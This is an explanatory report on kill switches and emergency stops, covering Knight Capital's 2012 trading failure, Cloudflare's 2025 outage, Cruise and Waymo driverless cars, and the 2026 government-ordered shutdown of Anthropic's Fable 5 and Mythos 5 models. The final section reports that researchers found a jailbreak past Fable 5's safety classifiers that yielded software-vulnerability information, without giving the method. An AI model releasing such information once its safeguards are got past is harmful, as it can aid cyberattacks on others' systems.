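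According to Maloney, the sponsor and the FDA believed that alerting doctors separately would have taken several months and might have led to deaths. The difference in death rates in the trial supports this belief. If even one in ten of the 200,000 users resembled the trial's patients, each month of delay would have meant roughly 90 extra deaths. The investigators could withdraw the drugs from everyone in the trial, but outside it each doctor had to find the patients taking them and decide whether to change their treatment.

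## Kill switches in software: Knight Capital and Cloudflare

The doctors who heard the 1989 drug warning had to find their patients one at a time. A company that runs software on its own servers can often change every copy within seconds, but a faulty stop spreads just as quickly. In 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital made a runaway system worse by trying to undo a software change. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare used a kill switch that had worked before, and websites accounting for 28% of its traffic stopped loading.

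### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS order router took each customer's *parent order* and sent one or more smaller *child orders* to exchanges to fill it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated what went wrong on 1 August 2012, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the fault back nine years.

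In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. The function counted the shares it had traded and stopped sending child orders once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 programmers moved the counter elsewhere in the software and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

Knight updated SMARS in July 2012 for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

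The staged installation probably could not have exposed the fault early, as such installations often do, because the orders that would carry the flag were not due until the programme opened. A spot check might also have missed the omission. Inspecting one server at random would have given a one-in-eight chance of finding it, and inspecting four would have given an even chance.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began sending staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". They sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

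Once trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth sent child orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unintended share holdings and $3.15 billion of unintended short positions. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of trading. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for over half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%, so the errors affected other investors too.

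### Why nobody stopped it sooner

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit when the market opened. Knight had not linked that limit to any control that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at the limit could have acted almost at once. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

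Knight relied on people to watch for the problem, using a tool that did not display the limits or send automatic alerts, and that lagged when trading was heavy. The SEC also found that Knight had no procedure for halting its order router, SMARS, when it malfunctioned, and no clear guidance for technology staff on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Staff looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. SMARS carried about 1% of US share trading, so halting it alone would have interrupted only a fraction of Knight's business.

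The staff then tried a *rollback*, returning the software to its earlier version by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The old Power Peg code was still on those servers, and incoming orders still carried the flag that activated it. If the router spread orders evenly, the rollback raised the share of flagged orders that triggered the fault from one in eight to all of them.

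The earlier version had been safe only because nothing activated Power Peg. That was no longer true when the rollback restored the old software.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying most of the findings. It was the SEC's first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule, which governs brokers that can send orders directly to exchanges (SEC, 2013).

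### Which duties call for a test

The Market Access Rule had applied to Knight for more than a year. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes or duplicates. Brokers must review the controls' effectiveness at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. The rule does not mention a kill switch or require anyone to practise a stop.

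Knight's reviews had not found the gaps. In the first one, the firm listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but it did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Testing existing controls cannot show that another is missing. The chief executive's 2012 certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, a drafting error that he did not notice.

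The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulator, is more explicit about testing. Its *Market Access Rule* describes periodic tests of the controls as the basis for the chief executive's certificate.

EU law names the kill switch. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders, at any or all of the exchanges and other venues they use. It calls this ability "kill functionality". Firms must also be able to trace every order to the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for it. The regulation treats the ability to stop and the testing of that ability separately:

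| Control | What the firm must be able to do | What it must test |
|---|---|---|
| Kill function | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders at once | Whether it withstands heavy order flow or market stress, every year |
| Algorithm off switch | Switch off an algorithm when stressed markets make that necessary | Whether this works before launch or a substantial update, in a separate test environment |
| Shutdown plan | Shut down without causing disorderly trading, and resume in good time where appropriate | The business continuity plan that contains these arrangements, every year |
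| Limit on repeated trades | Disable a system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person re-enables it | Whether it withstands heavy order flow or market stress, every year |
| Emergency contacts | Let staff with enough authority reach each other in time | The channels and out-of-hours procedures, periodically |

The stress tests are part of a yearly self-assessment. The firm's risk managers write a report on the assessment, internal auditors check the report if the firm has them, and senior managers approve it. The tests must include one at twice the highest message count of the previous six months and one at twice the highest trading volume. Neither expressly requires the firm to cancel all its orders, so a firm could run both without learning whether its kill function reaches every venue.

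The kill function alone would not have saved Knight. It cancels unfilled orders, but the market was filling Knight's orders and SMARS kept sending more. The limit on repeated trades addresses that failure better because it disables the system that generates the orders.

The regulation also forbids stress tests from affecting the live trading system. Knight's missing code was a fault in the live system. A test on a correctly built laboratory copy would not have found it, because the copy would have had the new code on all eight servers. The restriction is sensible, since cancelling every order as an experiment could disturb the market and lose money. But a firm can test the live system in smaller ways, such as comparing the software on every server, or placing a few small orders and cancelling them with the kill function.

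### What the UK regulator found

The UK kept the EU regulation, known as RTS 6, in its own law. For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Its staff read each firm's latest self-assessment and supporting documents, asked for further data and met with firms.

The self-assessments had improved since a review in 2018, and all ten firms had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. Most firms also kept complete lists of their algorithms, though some did not name the people approved to operate the algorithms. Some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for their controls, and some compliance staff poorly understood how the controls worked. In an emergency, those gaps could delay the decision to stop and the instruction to carry it out.

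The FCA found that some simulations were too simple or covered too narrow a range of market conditions. Firms that bought algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulations. A few self-assessments left out parts of the regulation, such as training for compliance staff.

The FCA's published findings do not cover the kill function or whether any firm had cancelled all its orders, in a drill or in a real incident. The FCA may have checked this and found nothing worth reporting. The review relied mainly on documents and discussions, which auditors consider weaker evidence than re-performing a control.

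The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, adds that the regulator had used attestations (formal assurances from a firm) with two firms. It had made no further data requests since the review ended.

### Cloudflare's kill switch

Cloudflare's servers stand between websites and their visitors and filter out attacks. On 5 December 2025, its engineers were protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They were gradually rolling out an increase in the memory that the servers use to inspect incoming requests. An internal testing tool, which had no effect on customers' traffic, could not handle the larger size, so they decided to turn it off.

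Cloudflare staff turned off a filtering rule with a kill switch that disables individual rules across the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) reports that staff had used the switch several times before and followed the standard procedure this time, but had never applied it to a rule whose action was "execute".

Most rules do something simple to a request, such as blocking or logging it. An "execute" rule runs a second set of rules, and the testing tool depended on one. The kill switch correctly skipped the "execute" rule, but a later part of the program still tried to read the results of the second set, which did not exist. This bug, which had been in the code for many years, caused an error, and visitors saw a blank page instead of the website.

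The fault affected sites that ran on an older version of Cloudflare's software and also used its standard package of filtering rules. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served. The newer version, written in a different programming language, did not fail.

The change went out at 08:47 UTC, and automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic had recovered a minute later. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the outside monitoring service ThousandEyes, puts the outage at roughly 08:48 to 09:10.

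Twenty-one of the 25 minutes passed between the declaration and the reversal, even though Cloudflare had identified the problem soon after making the change. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a recovery plan published two weeks later, attributes part of the delay to security systems that kept staff from reaching the tools they needed. The reversal spread across the network in about a minute, so access was a bigger obstacle than the speed of the switch.

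Cloudflare's earlier successes with the switch were evidence only about the kinds of rule on which staff had used it. If staff had used it 30 times without failure, all on rules that block or log requests, the method in the first section would give a 95% upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate for similar rules. But they had never used it on an "execute" rule, so the record could not rule out a 100% failure rate for those rules. When they first did, nearly every request to the affected sites failed.

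This kind of fault is easy to find once somebody tries the right case, because the program fails the same way every time. Cloudflare's report mentions four common actions: block, log, skip and execute. With two software versions, and with or without the standard rule package, there are 16 combinations (4 × 2 × 2), and the outage occurred in one of them. Testing each combination once would have been more useful than running hundreds of tests on "block" rules, just as the Salem breakers needed a test of each trip device.

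The outage is not a good reason to have fewer kill switches. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) argues that every system eventually behaves in unexpected ways, and that operators then need as many ways as possible to change it while it runs. Cloudflare's switch had helped contain earlier incidents. But a kill switch is also software that acts on a live system, so it needs the same testing as the rest of that system's software.

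### Slower changes and faster repairs

Cloudflare already released new software in stages. Each service's team had to define in advance what counted as success or failure, how the release would proceed and what to do if it went wrong. A release went first to the company's own employees and then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. If the measurements turned bad at any stage, the system could restore the previous version automatically.

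Changes to settings, including the kill switch, had bypassed this process. Another setting change had caused an outage of about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November 2025, and Cloudflare had not finished its remedies by 5 December. Its later report on the completed work, also called *Code Orange*, describes a new system that releases settings in stages, monitors the results and reverses bad changes automatically. The system can cover control flags like the one involved in December. When Cloudflare's services receive faulty data, they now keep using the last settings that worked where possible.

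A staged rollout would probably have exposed the December fault quickly. If each request had a 28% chance of failing, the chance of ten independent requests all succeeding would be 0.72¹⁰, or 3.7%. But the first stage has to include the customers at risk, because a trial confined to sites on the newer software would have missed the fault, however many requests it covered.

Staging a change that is meant to stop something harmful lets the harm continue for longer. Suppose that a stop has a 1% chance of breaking all traffic for 25 minutes, and that a small first stage would reveal the fault but delay the full stop by five minutes. Staging then prevents an average of 0.25 minutes of total outage (0.01 × 25) but adds five minutes of the original harm. It is worthwhile if that harm is less than a twentieth as bad per minute as a total outage. In December the testing tool was harming nobody, so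 Cloudflare did not need an instant stop. For a severe attack, an instant stop may still be the right choice.

Cloudflare says that "in most cases" its internal changes no longer reach the whole network at once. That makes sense, but staff will get less practice with any fast route that remains, so they will have to rehearse it.

Another outage occurred on 20 February 2026, while the programme was under way. Cloudflare (2026) explains that some work on customers' internet addresses still required manual steps, which were risky because they were close to the live network. Removing such steps was one of the programme's goals.

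### Rehearsing the stop and the return

In a *planned failure exercise*, staff disable part of a service, or act as though it had failed, and practise restoring it. Cloudflare held one on 7 April 2026, after smaller exercises within teams. More than 200 people practised the company's "break glass" procedures, which give staff emergency access when the normal route is unavailable. Before the programme, only a handful of people had this emergency access, and it covered few tools. Cloudflare built backup access for 18 important services.

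This exercise addressed a cause of the delay in December. But Cloudflare's account of it omits the completion times, how many people failed to get access, and what the company had to fix afterwards, so outsiders know only that a large drill took place.

According to the SEC, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise in October 2011, ten months before the Power Peg failure. When trading resumed on Monday, one desk was still using that data to generate automatic price quotes. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million.

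After the exercise, Knight restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow, because Knight had not considered whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders and still could not test whether they were relying on out-of-date data.

Critics of live exercises could fairly cite Knight's loss. A company can limit the danger by starting with a small share of the system and deciding in advance when to abandon the exercise. It should also treat the return to normal operation as part of the exercise, since Knight lost the money after staff thought the test was over.

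### Every kind of target, and the way back

A company that wants to test its kill switch needs a list of everything the switch can act on. It should update the list whenever engineers add a new kind of target. Knight's list would have included all eight servers, and Cloudflare's would have included every type of rule on each version of the software.

Such lists grow quickly, because each new yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations. Engineers often save time by testing every pair of conditions instead of every full combination. For Cloudflare's 16 combinations, eight tests are enough to cover every pair. But the December fault occurred only when three conditions were present together, and only half of the possible eight-test plans include that combination. When the full list is this short, testing all of it is safer.

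Automatic rollbacks need their own tests because they run only when a release goes wrong. Cloudflare released one of its services more than 50 times in a single week, which gave its engineers plenty of practice at releasing software, but successful releases don't test the rollback. Engineers can test it with a seeded case, by releasing a deliberately faulty version to a small, isolated group of servers and checking that the system withdraws it.

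A rollback test should also use current orders, data and settings, because the earlier version may no longer work with them. Knight's old code was harmless until orders began to carry the reused flag. Similarly, when a developer restores an earlier language model, the software around it may have changed. The test should measure the time from the decision to reverse a change until normal service resumes. Timing only the spread of Cloudflare's reversal would have given about one minute and missed most of the delay.

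## Driverless cars: Cruise and Waymo

A driverless car that stops is still on the road, where it can block an ambulance or rest on an injured person, whereas a web service that stops leaves visitors with a blank page. Stops have gone wrong in opposite ways in San Francisco. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, stopped with a pedestrian underneath and then drove on. In December 2025, cars run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, stood waiting at dark traffic lights when they needed to move.

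### Three ways to stop a driverless car

The car's own software can put it into a safe state, usually within seconds. The car may stop where it is, pull over, or wait for a remote assistant to answer a question.

The operator can ground the fleet by refusing new rides and telling the cars to park or return to a depot.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that driverless cars need for testing and commercial service, and it can restrict, suspend or revoke them. Its orders apply only on California's roads.

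### Cruise, 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., a Nissan with a human driver struck a pedestrian at Fifth and Market Streets and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped less than two seconds later. The engineering consultancy Exponent, whose analysis Cruise (2024) filed with the state's utilities commission, judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

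The stop would have worked if the car had stayed where it was. But the software wrongly registered a side collision, which triggered a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. Although the car was already in that lane, its map had the lane's edge mislabelled, so the software rejected the position and searched for another. The car moved about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph, and dragged the pedestrian with it. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

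The car's side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view, and the software briefly detected them but did not track her after the impact. It ordered an immediate stop because one wheel was turning out of step with the others, which it treated as a fault in the car. A log that recorded only "fault detected, vehicle stopped" would have looked like a success, even though the software never recognised that a person was under the car.

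### What the regulator knew, and when

The DMV's power to suspend a permit depended on somebody telling it about the second movement.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 October, 3:45 a.m. | A Cruise manager tells colleagues on an internal channel that the car moved with the pedestrian underneath |
| 3 October, 6:28 a.m. | Cruise staff receive a link to the full 45-second video |
| 3 October, later | Cruise briefs the DMV and the federal road safety regulator without mentioning the dragging |
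| 13 October | The DMV receives the full video |
| 24 October | The DMV suspends Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service |

According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video shown at the 3 October meeting ended with the car's first stop, and the department learned from another government agency about the dragging that followed. Cruise employees said that they had played the full video, or tried to, and that poor internet connections had interfered. More than 100 people at the company knew about the dragging before the meetings. They had planned to show the video without explaining it.

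Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, could not establish conclusively which video the DMV had seen. It found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead anyone, but it had not interviewed the regulators. The federal regulator received the full video on 3 October, but Cruise's report that day omitted the dragging, and its ten-day report did not correct the omission. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. That admission makes the law firm's charitable view of Cruise's intent harder to accept, at least for the written reports.

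The DMV's suspension order was strong. It took effect immediately, a request for a hearing would not delay it, and police could impound any car that violated it. Cruise could not return until it showed that it had corrected the faults. But the DMV was slow to learn of the hazard. It acted 22 days after the crash but only 11 days after it received the full video. Cruise employees say that San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies had watched that video and discussed the dragging on 3 October. If so, the DMV could have acted about ten days sooner if public agencies routinely shared crash evidence.

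The order also left Cruise free to drive elsewhere. *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reports that the company at first paused its service only in San Francisco, and that a spokesperson said services in Austin, Houston, Phoenix and Miami would not be affected. Because the fault was in software and a map, the state line was a poor boundary for the stop. A federal safety recall and large layoffs at Cruise followed. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, Cruise is the only company to have lost both its commercial permit and its driverless testing permit. Unlike many of the bodies in earlier sections, the DMV has therefore shown that it will use its stop authority against a major operator.

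### The power cut of 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the answer before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

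Waymo at first claimed that its data on stopped cars was confidential, then released some of it. According to Waymo (2026), 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transport authority, SFCTA, both wrongly gave the number of stops as a number of cars. Each car made about two stops on average, and some stops were ordinary waits in traffic.

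Waymo did not publish how long the stops lasted. At the two-minute minimum they would add up to 53 hours, and some were far longer. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's emergency services, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because of a disabled Waymo car. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold.

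Requests for help began to surge at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its ride service at 5:55. The city received the most reports after the suspension, between 6 and 8 p.m., while Waymo was still parking cars or returning them to depots. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a software failure in the cars.

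On 8 June 2025, during an emergency before the blackout, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without an effective response, until the mayor texted Waymo. In November, the company announced that its remote assistance had passed an outside audit against industry best practice, according to a news report carried by techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*. The blackout overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistance a month later.

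### Why remote help fell behind

KQED reported that in March 2026 Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, although SFCTA writes that the company declined to give the ratio of operators to cars. A simple model shows how such an arrangement can work well day after day and then fail suddenly.

Suppose the operators available to one city can answer 20 requests a minute, and that during a blackout each moving car needs an answer every 20 minutes on average. If 800 cars are on the road, they start by making 40 requests a minute, twice what the operators can handle. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue stops growing when 400 cars are standing still and the other 400 are making 20 requests a minute.

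In general, with *N* cars, *c* answers a minute and *T* minutes between a car's requests, the number of cars waiting settles near

N − cT,

as long as that is above zero. Each car then waits about N/c − T minutes.

| Cars in the blackout | Cars standing still | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Almost none | Very short |
| 800 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 1,600 | 1,200 | 60 minutes |

In this model, doubling the fleet from 800 to 1,600 cars triples the number standing still. A trial with 200 cars would have revealed no problem. Waymo says its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages, as the model would predict.

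Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which lets cars cross with fewer confirmations. In the model, this lengthens *T*. If each car sent a request every 45 minutes instead of every 20, the same operators could keep up with 800 cars. But marking a region as blacked out also removes a human check from some crossings, so a test of the change should count dangerous crossings as well as stalled cars. Waymo told city supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no figure for extra staff.

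### When standing still is safe

The right stop depends on what is around the car.

| Situation | Safer response | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A person is under the car | Stay still | Cruise's car pulled over and dragged her |
| Traffic lights are out across a district | Cross carefully, or park clear of the junction | Some Waymo cars waited at the junction |
| An ambulance or fire engine needs the lane | Get out of the way | Waymo cars blocked emergency vehicles |

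After a collision, a car that moves off could do terrible harm to anyone underneath, while staying put usually delays other drivers. If dragging a person is a thousand times as bad as blocking the lane, the car should stay still whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds about one in a thousand.

The harm done by a stalled car blocking a lane depends on how many other cars are stalled. Suppose that each stalled car has a 1% chance of being on the route an ambulance needs, independently of the others. The chance that at least one blocks the ambulance is then about 10% with ten stalled cars and about 63% with a hundred. Drivers can also go around one stalled car more easily than around several. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so operators might have to free particular cars first.

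City staff can drive a stalled car away if it has a steering wheel. SFMTA warns that newer models without human controls would need towing, which would make a mass stop harder to clear. A stop that is safe for one car may therefore be unsafe for a fleet, much as shutting down an AI service can harm customers who depend on it.

### The freeway ban of 2026

The DMV's next major stop was narrower, blocking Waymo's robotaxis only from freeways. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May 2026 because its cars were driving into construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says* (2026) reports that the cars returned to freeways in July.

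On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", but let the company's service continue on city streets. The DMV did this by modifying Waymo's permit (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

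The ban came five days after the second incident. Waymo paused commercial freeway rides in all its markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*), so the stop extended beyond the regulator's territory.

A narrow stop also limits the harm from stopping. Waymo claims that its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in San Francisco. If that is roughly right, grounding the whole fleet over a freeway fault would have put many city passengers in more dangerous cars. But cars that miss closed roads and police vehicles on freeways may have similar weaknesses elsewhere. Waymo's other stops in 2026 support that worry. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

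According to the DMV, the November incidents happened after Waymo had made corrections and despite an earlier restriction. The ban will stay until Waymo demonstrates effective repairs. Miles on open freeways are weak evidence about this fault, so the demonstration should count encounters with closed work zones. Waymo would need about 300 encounters without an incursion to rule out a failure rate above 1% at 95% confidence. Three cars that meet the same closure with the same software should not count as three independent tests.

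### What California's rules test

California's current rules let the DMV revoke a permit for an "imminent hazard" or an "unreasonable risk", although Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that they do not define the second term. New emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also electronically order a company to clear its cars from an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct them to leave, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company that breaks this rule may lose some or all of its permission to operate its cars.

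California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* requires the company to "issue direction to its fleet". A company could send that direction on time while some cars stayed stuck in traffic. A useful drill would time the whole stop, from the official's message until the last car has left. Inspectors could test the hotline with unannounced calls, including some during a simulated surge, since almost any company would probably answer quickly on a quiet morning.

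Before a company can offer driverless rides in ordinary cars, it must test with a driver on board and then without one, for at least 100,000 miles in total. California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the company must also submit a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicles and their operation are safe. The mileage can expose common faults but not rare ones. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before the October 2023 crash, their first to injure a pedestrian. If such a crash happens once in five million miles on average, a 100,000-mile trial has a 2% chance of including one.

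Simulations and track tests can stage rare events if engineers think of the right ones. A track test for the Cruise fault would need a dummy under the car and runs with both a correct map and a wrong one. For the blackout, a company could send hundreds of simulated requests to its real remote operators during a normal shift and measure how long they took to answer, without stopping any cars in the street.

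Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. That training helps a firefighter who meets a stalled car, but it does not test whether the company can cope when dozens of cars need help at once. SFMTA has asked the state to require operators to have emergency plans and test them with public agencies, through tabletop exercises and, where requested, on the road. Waymo told the utilities commission that the blackout had raised no safety issue for the commission to address and that the company had already identified improvements. Koopman disagrees with that kind of reassurance. He told Insurance Journal, in *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

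In September 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) published a proposed decision in the same proceeding. The decision has no legal effect unless the commission votes for it. SFMTA wants the requirements to grow with the fleet, so that operators would have to repeat their exercises as they add cars, because a remote assistance team that can handle 200 cars in a blackout may leave half the fleet stopped when there are 800.

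## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government decided that a new AI model was dangerous. On 12 June it used *export controls*, the rules on what American companies may supply to foreigners, to bar Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone that evening. California could take driverless cars off its roads because the companies needed a state permit, but the US government had no such permit to withdraw. An order President Trump had signed ten days earlier let officials vet advanced models before release only if the developer agreed, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*.

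The company had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for general use and had *safety classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations.

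### Ninety minutes' notice

The 90 minutes mentioned in accounts of the shutdown was the notice given, not the time the shutdown took. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) quotes an Anthropic source as saying that the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also describes the 90 minutes as a deadline, again based on a source on Anthropic's side.

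The models were still running when the deadline passed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives 5:21 p.m. as the time the written order arrived. The times of the later notices come from copies kept by two outage trackers, IsDown (*We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026) and Pingoru (*Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026).

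| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon warns officials about Fable 5 |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 1:00 p.m. | The government phones with a 90-minute deadline |
| 5:21 p.m. | The written directive arrives |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud business announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
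| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |

The stop therefore took a little over four and a half hours from the written order, or nine hours from the phone call. The end time is approximate because it comes from a status notice, which shows when somebody posted a message, not when the last request failed. About a day passed between Amazon's warning and the loss of access, and most of that time was spent deciding whether to stop. In December 2025, Cloudflare's engineers also lost most of their time before they sent the reversal.

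### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Amazon's researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and Fable 5 had given them information about software weaknesses that it was supposed to withhold. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios.

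David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By his account, Amodei refused and the administration reluctantly issued the order. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access. Another official said other models did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. By that reasoning, even a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards was worrying because of the model behind them.

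Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gave a further reason, citing unnamed sources who said officials were worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Semafor could not establish how the White House had learned of the matter, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it with the company.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. The company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and none had found a *universal* jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the only evidence it had received was verbal. It argued that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry. It accepted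 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report, which contained one demonstration of how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model it tried, including several less capable ones, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw the report through Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system normally ask.

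If those tests are right, the stop did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model. But Anthropic ran the tests in defense of its own product, and they cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained. Officials also had to consider whether somebody else might get further, and Anthropic had said that people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that the directive is not public. Most of the record is second-hand, so an outsider can't yet say whether this was a real demand or a spurious stop.

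Some critics suspected a different motive. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that could have allowed their use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Sacks denied any connection. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which somewhat supports his denial.

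### A switch coarser than the order

The directive covered foreign nationals, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The company therefore had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of cutting off the people the order covered.

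Blocking users by location would have been easier, but it would not have satisfied the order. Suppose a model has 100 users. Seventy are abroad, including one American, and 30 are in the United States, including three foreign nationals. Blocking everyone abroad would cut off the American and leave the three foreign nationals with access.

| Switch | Foreign nationals still served | Americans cut off |
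|---|---|---|
| By nationality | 0 | 0 |
| By location | 3 | 1 |
| Whole model | 0 | 28 |

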